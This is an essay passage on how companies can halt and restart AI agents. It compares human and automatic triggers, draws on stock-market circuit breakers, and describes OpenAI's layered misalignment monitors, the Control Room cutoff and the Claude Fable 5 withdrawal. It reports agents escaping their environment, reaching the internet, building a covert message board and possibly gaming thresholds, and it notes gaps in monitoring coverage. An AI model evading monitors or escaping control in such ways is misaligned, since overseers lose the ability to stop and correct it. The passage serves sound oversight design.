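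Staff may stop reading the alerts. IBM's *Pengurangan Kelelahan Peringatan dengan Agen AI*, an Indonesian page on alert fatigue, cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra of 2,000 security analysts. Their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 per cent of them, because so many were false and the analysts were worn out. The figures are rough, since Vectra and IBM both sell products they say reduce alerts, and analysts may not know exactly how many they ignore.

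When OpenAI's Astra models work as agents, a monitor can pause a conversation if the agent may have misunderstood its instructions while handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises users to compare the findings with what they wanted, and to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether it should continue. That is the right default, but a user who has resumed after twenty harmless pauses may resume after the next one without reading the findings.

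### Three ways to arrange the decision

A company can let a person decide whether to halt the system, require a person to justify letting it continue, or have it halt on a preset trigger. The table applies each arrangement to the retailer's fifty agents, which together take 100 actions a minute. It assumes the monitor takes 10 minutes to raise an alert and a halt takes 5 minutes to reach every agent.

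| Arrangement | Actions before the halt takes effect | If staff remain unsure | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides after a 35-minute discussion | 5,000 | The person chooses | The agents keep running |
| Staff must clear the alert within 30 minutes | Up to 4,500 | The agents halt | The agents halt only if software enforces the limit |
| A preset trigger halts the agents | 1,500 | The agents have already halted | The agents have already halted |

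Requiring staff to justify continuing saves little time here, but it does mean that doubt leads to a halt, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule. However, staff may all be asleep when an alert comes at three in the morning, and the rule then has no effect unless software carries it out.

The preset trigger is the fastest of the three, but it also halts the agents for every false alarm that reaches the limit. It suits cases where harm builds up faster than people can respond and a halt causes little disruption. The hospital should probably keep a person in charge of switching off its whole system, though software could safely stop the new version from reaching more wards.

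### Stock-exchange circuit breakers

US stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall by a preset amount, after the crash of October 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 per cent below its previous close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. The two shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, the 7 per cent halt took effect on four days. Because it was automatic, it didn't depend on an official being willing to order it.

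A trigger can go out of date, as an earlier version of the rule did. The exchanges had set the limits in points of the Dow Jones index, so as the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. In October 1997 trading stopped after a drop of about 4.5 per cent, and the exchanges switched to percentages the next year. A company that limits its agents to a fixed number of refunds an hour could have the same problem as its business grows.

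An automatic trigger can change the behaviour it is meant to control. Under the stock market circuit breaker that China introduced in January 2016, a 5 per cent fall in the main index paused trading for 15 minutes and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The two limits were so close together that after the first halt, traders had good reason to sell before the second. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule after four trading days in force. Similarly, an AI agent that learns where the limit lies might keep just below it.

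Stock-market circuit breakers are only a partial precedent for automatic AI halts. A 7 per cent fall in an index can be measured directly, but a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can only estimate whether the agent is doing something wrong. Trading can also resume automatically after 15 minutes because the pause gives people time to reconsider their orders, whereas a pause alone does not fix a faulty agent.

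### OpenAI's plan for autonomous shutdown

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was working towards tiered responses to its models' misbehaviour, up to "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. The technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes similar tiers for reinforcement learning. Depending on a problem's severity, OpenAI would contain it immediately, correct it while training continues, or correct it before the next training run.

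By November the company had described much of the technology this would need. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the first layer uses detectors that need little computing power. They look for patterns in a model's internal activity and are set to allow some false alarms so that they miss less. A second model then reads the agent's reasoning and use of tools. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence. The most advanced training runs and OpenAI's internal coding agents skip the first layer.

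In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Two cases suggest that OpenAI's monitoring system is fast. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September, when a model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September case is better evidence because it wasn't a replay. But training continued while the team investigated, so the system evidently had not stopped it.

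Control Room, the service that cuts research jobs off from their models, could let a monitor trigger the cutoff. Raj reports that a monitoring system can itself send the request to terminate a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese press report, the system can raise an alert or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. OpenAI has not disclosed which findings lead to a pause without a person's approval.

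OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that model output also stops if the Control Room service itself goes down, a design engineers call "failing closed". In early November this covered research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company was about to extend it to the rest, according to The Insider. An attacker who disabled Control Room would therefore stop the research rather than free the agents. But an ordinary outage would also stop the research. If Control Room failed for three hours, as OpenAI's control plane once did, every research job that depends on it would stop for that long.

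OpenAI also applies automatic halts to its customers' agents, though each halt covers a single conversation. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, warns that the monitor runs at the same time as the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor finds a problem. The monitor also doesn't run on one of the several interfaces customers can use to connect to the models. A developer tired of false alarms could perhaps avoid the halts by switching to that interface.

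### What is left for assurance staff to do

Automatic triggers give assurance staff more to do before an incident and less during it. Setting a trigger takes knowledge from several people. At the wholesaler, safety staff can estimate how much harm a fault would do and how often an alert is real, and the manager who runs the payments knows what a halt costs. She should approve the threshold, because she will have to deal with the false alarms.

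The trigger should also specify how much of the system to halt. At the retailer, software could freeze the agent that set off the alert while a person decides whether to halt the other 49.

Staff also have to find out what a trigger misses, which is harder than counting its false alarms because a miss produces no alert. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends for further review a random 5 per cent of the activity its first layer clears. Suppose a company did this with 100,000 actions that its monitor had cleared, and the reviewers found three bad ones among the 5,000 they checked. The company would estimate that the monitor had missed about 60 in all, but with so few finds the true number could plausibly be from about 12 to 175. OpenAI also tests its monitors with simulated attacks and has people try to defeat them.

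An internal auditor can check things that the team running the trigger might overlook or prefer not to mention. She can find out who last changed the threshold and why, and whether anyone turned the trigger off during a busy week and forgot to turn it back on. She can also send a harmless test case through every route an agent might use, including routes as easy to overlook as Anthropic's contractor chats.

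Preset triggers work well for faults that people have anticipated. Agents at OpenAI built a message board out of folder names, and it is hard to imagine anyone having set a trigger for that. A company should therefore preserve people's right to halt the system, even where software can do it faster.

### What has to happen before a restart

The decision rule also applies to restarts. Suppose the wholesaler's engineers find that a supplier changed its bank details, which explains the alert, and lower their estimate of the chance of fraud from 5 per cent to 0.5. Restarting the agent now risks $10,000 on average, and another night without it costs $20,000, so they should restart it. If they still put the chance at 2 per cent, they should wait. A company can also demand better evidence for a restart than for a halt, because the agent does no further damage while people investigate.

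Few laws deal with this decision. Perez found that none of the seven binding requirements to stop AI systems fully specifies what a company must preserve or when operation may resume.

In its guide for developers, OpenAI says that after an automatic halt, a customer's software should send no further actions for that conversation and should not retry the task. The customer should keep the records of the agent's requests and tool calls, compare them with the work it wanted done, and check any changes the agent has already made. OpenAI adds that a record showing a successful block does not confirm that the agent stopped, so the customer must also check whether it did.

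Whoever wants to restart a system should be able to explain what went wrong and why it won't happen again. An honest explanation can still be too narrow, as OpenAI's was when it restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

A better test is to replay what went wrong. After a model misbehaved in limited internal use, OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the behaviour it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under continued monitoring. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that OpenAI replayed the earlier incidents before restoring limited access. The new safeguards caught significantly more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated the remaining failures as low in severity. In one of them, the model tried a command that could have terminated several running programs. How serious that is depends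 on which programs they were, so someone outside the team that wants the model back should rate the failures.

Restarts can also happen in stages. When OpenAI moved its paused research jobs to more secure environments after the Hugging Face incident, it prioritized safety and alignment work. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations to run again. To prevent anyone from accidentally restarting the model behind most of the attack, OpenAI moved its saved versions into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

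### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

The most complete public example of a staged restart is Anthropic's, which followed an order from outside the company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use, but Fable 5 had classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

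Three days later the US Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. The order covered only foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, so the halt was much wider than the order required. The government said that someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific finding about national security.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. Under the decision rule, it thought p × H was small and C was large. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

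The models came back in stages. By 26 June the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide, 19 days after the withdrawal. In the meantime, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the demonstrated bypass. Perez sees the return as a structured reopening conditioned on evidence, a process that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect.

The model returned gradually after a repair aimed at a specific fault, which is more than OpenAI has disclosed about 7 July. But the classifier blocked one known bypass, which doesn't show that there were no others. The government never published its order, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would have satisfied it or who approved each stage. Because the order came from outside Anthropic, the episode gives almost no evidence about whether the company's own staff could have halted the model or delayed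 its return.

### Must the person who ordered the halt agree to the restart?

In the Fable 5 case, anyone who wanted the model restored had to satisfy the government that had stopped it. A company could similarly require the consent of the on-call responder who stopped its agents before anyone restarts them. A manager who didn't see what the responder saw may restart the system without understanding the danger, as may have happened at OpenAI on 7 July.

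Giving the responder a veto over restarting has practical problems, though. She may be asleep or on holiday, and an automatic halt has no responder. Other staff could also press her to change her mind, since she would be the only obstacle to restarting. Managers would probably become less willing to let junior employees order a halt if every halt gave those employees lasting control over the system. The US offshore rule avoids this by leaving the restart to the person with ultimate work authority.

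A reasonable compromise is for the company to hear the responder's objections to a restart without needing her consent. At the retailer, she could lift a halt of a single agent herself. Restarting all fifty would take two signatures, one from the head of customer support and one from a member of the safety team who doesn't report to her. Both would first have to read the responder's account of the halt and answer any objection in writing. If she still thought the restart was dangerous, the agents would stay off until the executive outside her reporting line ruled on it. After an automatic halt, the safety team's on-call responder would write the account instead, including anything the trigger didn't record.
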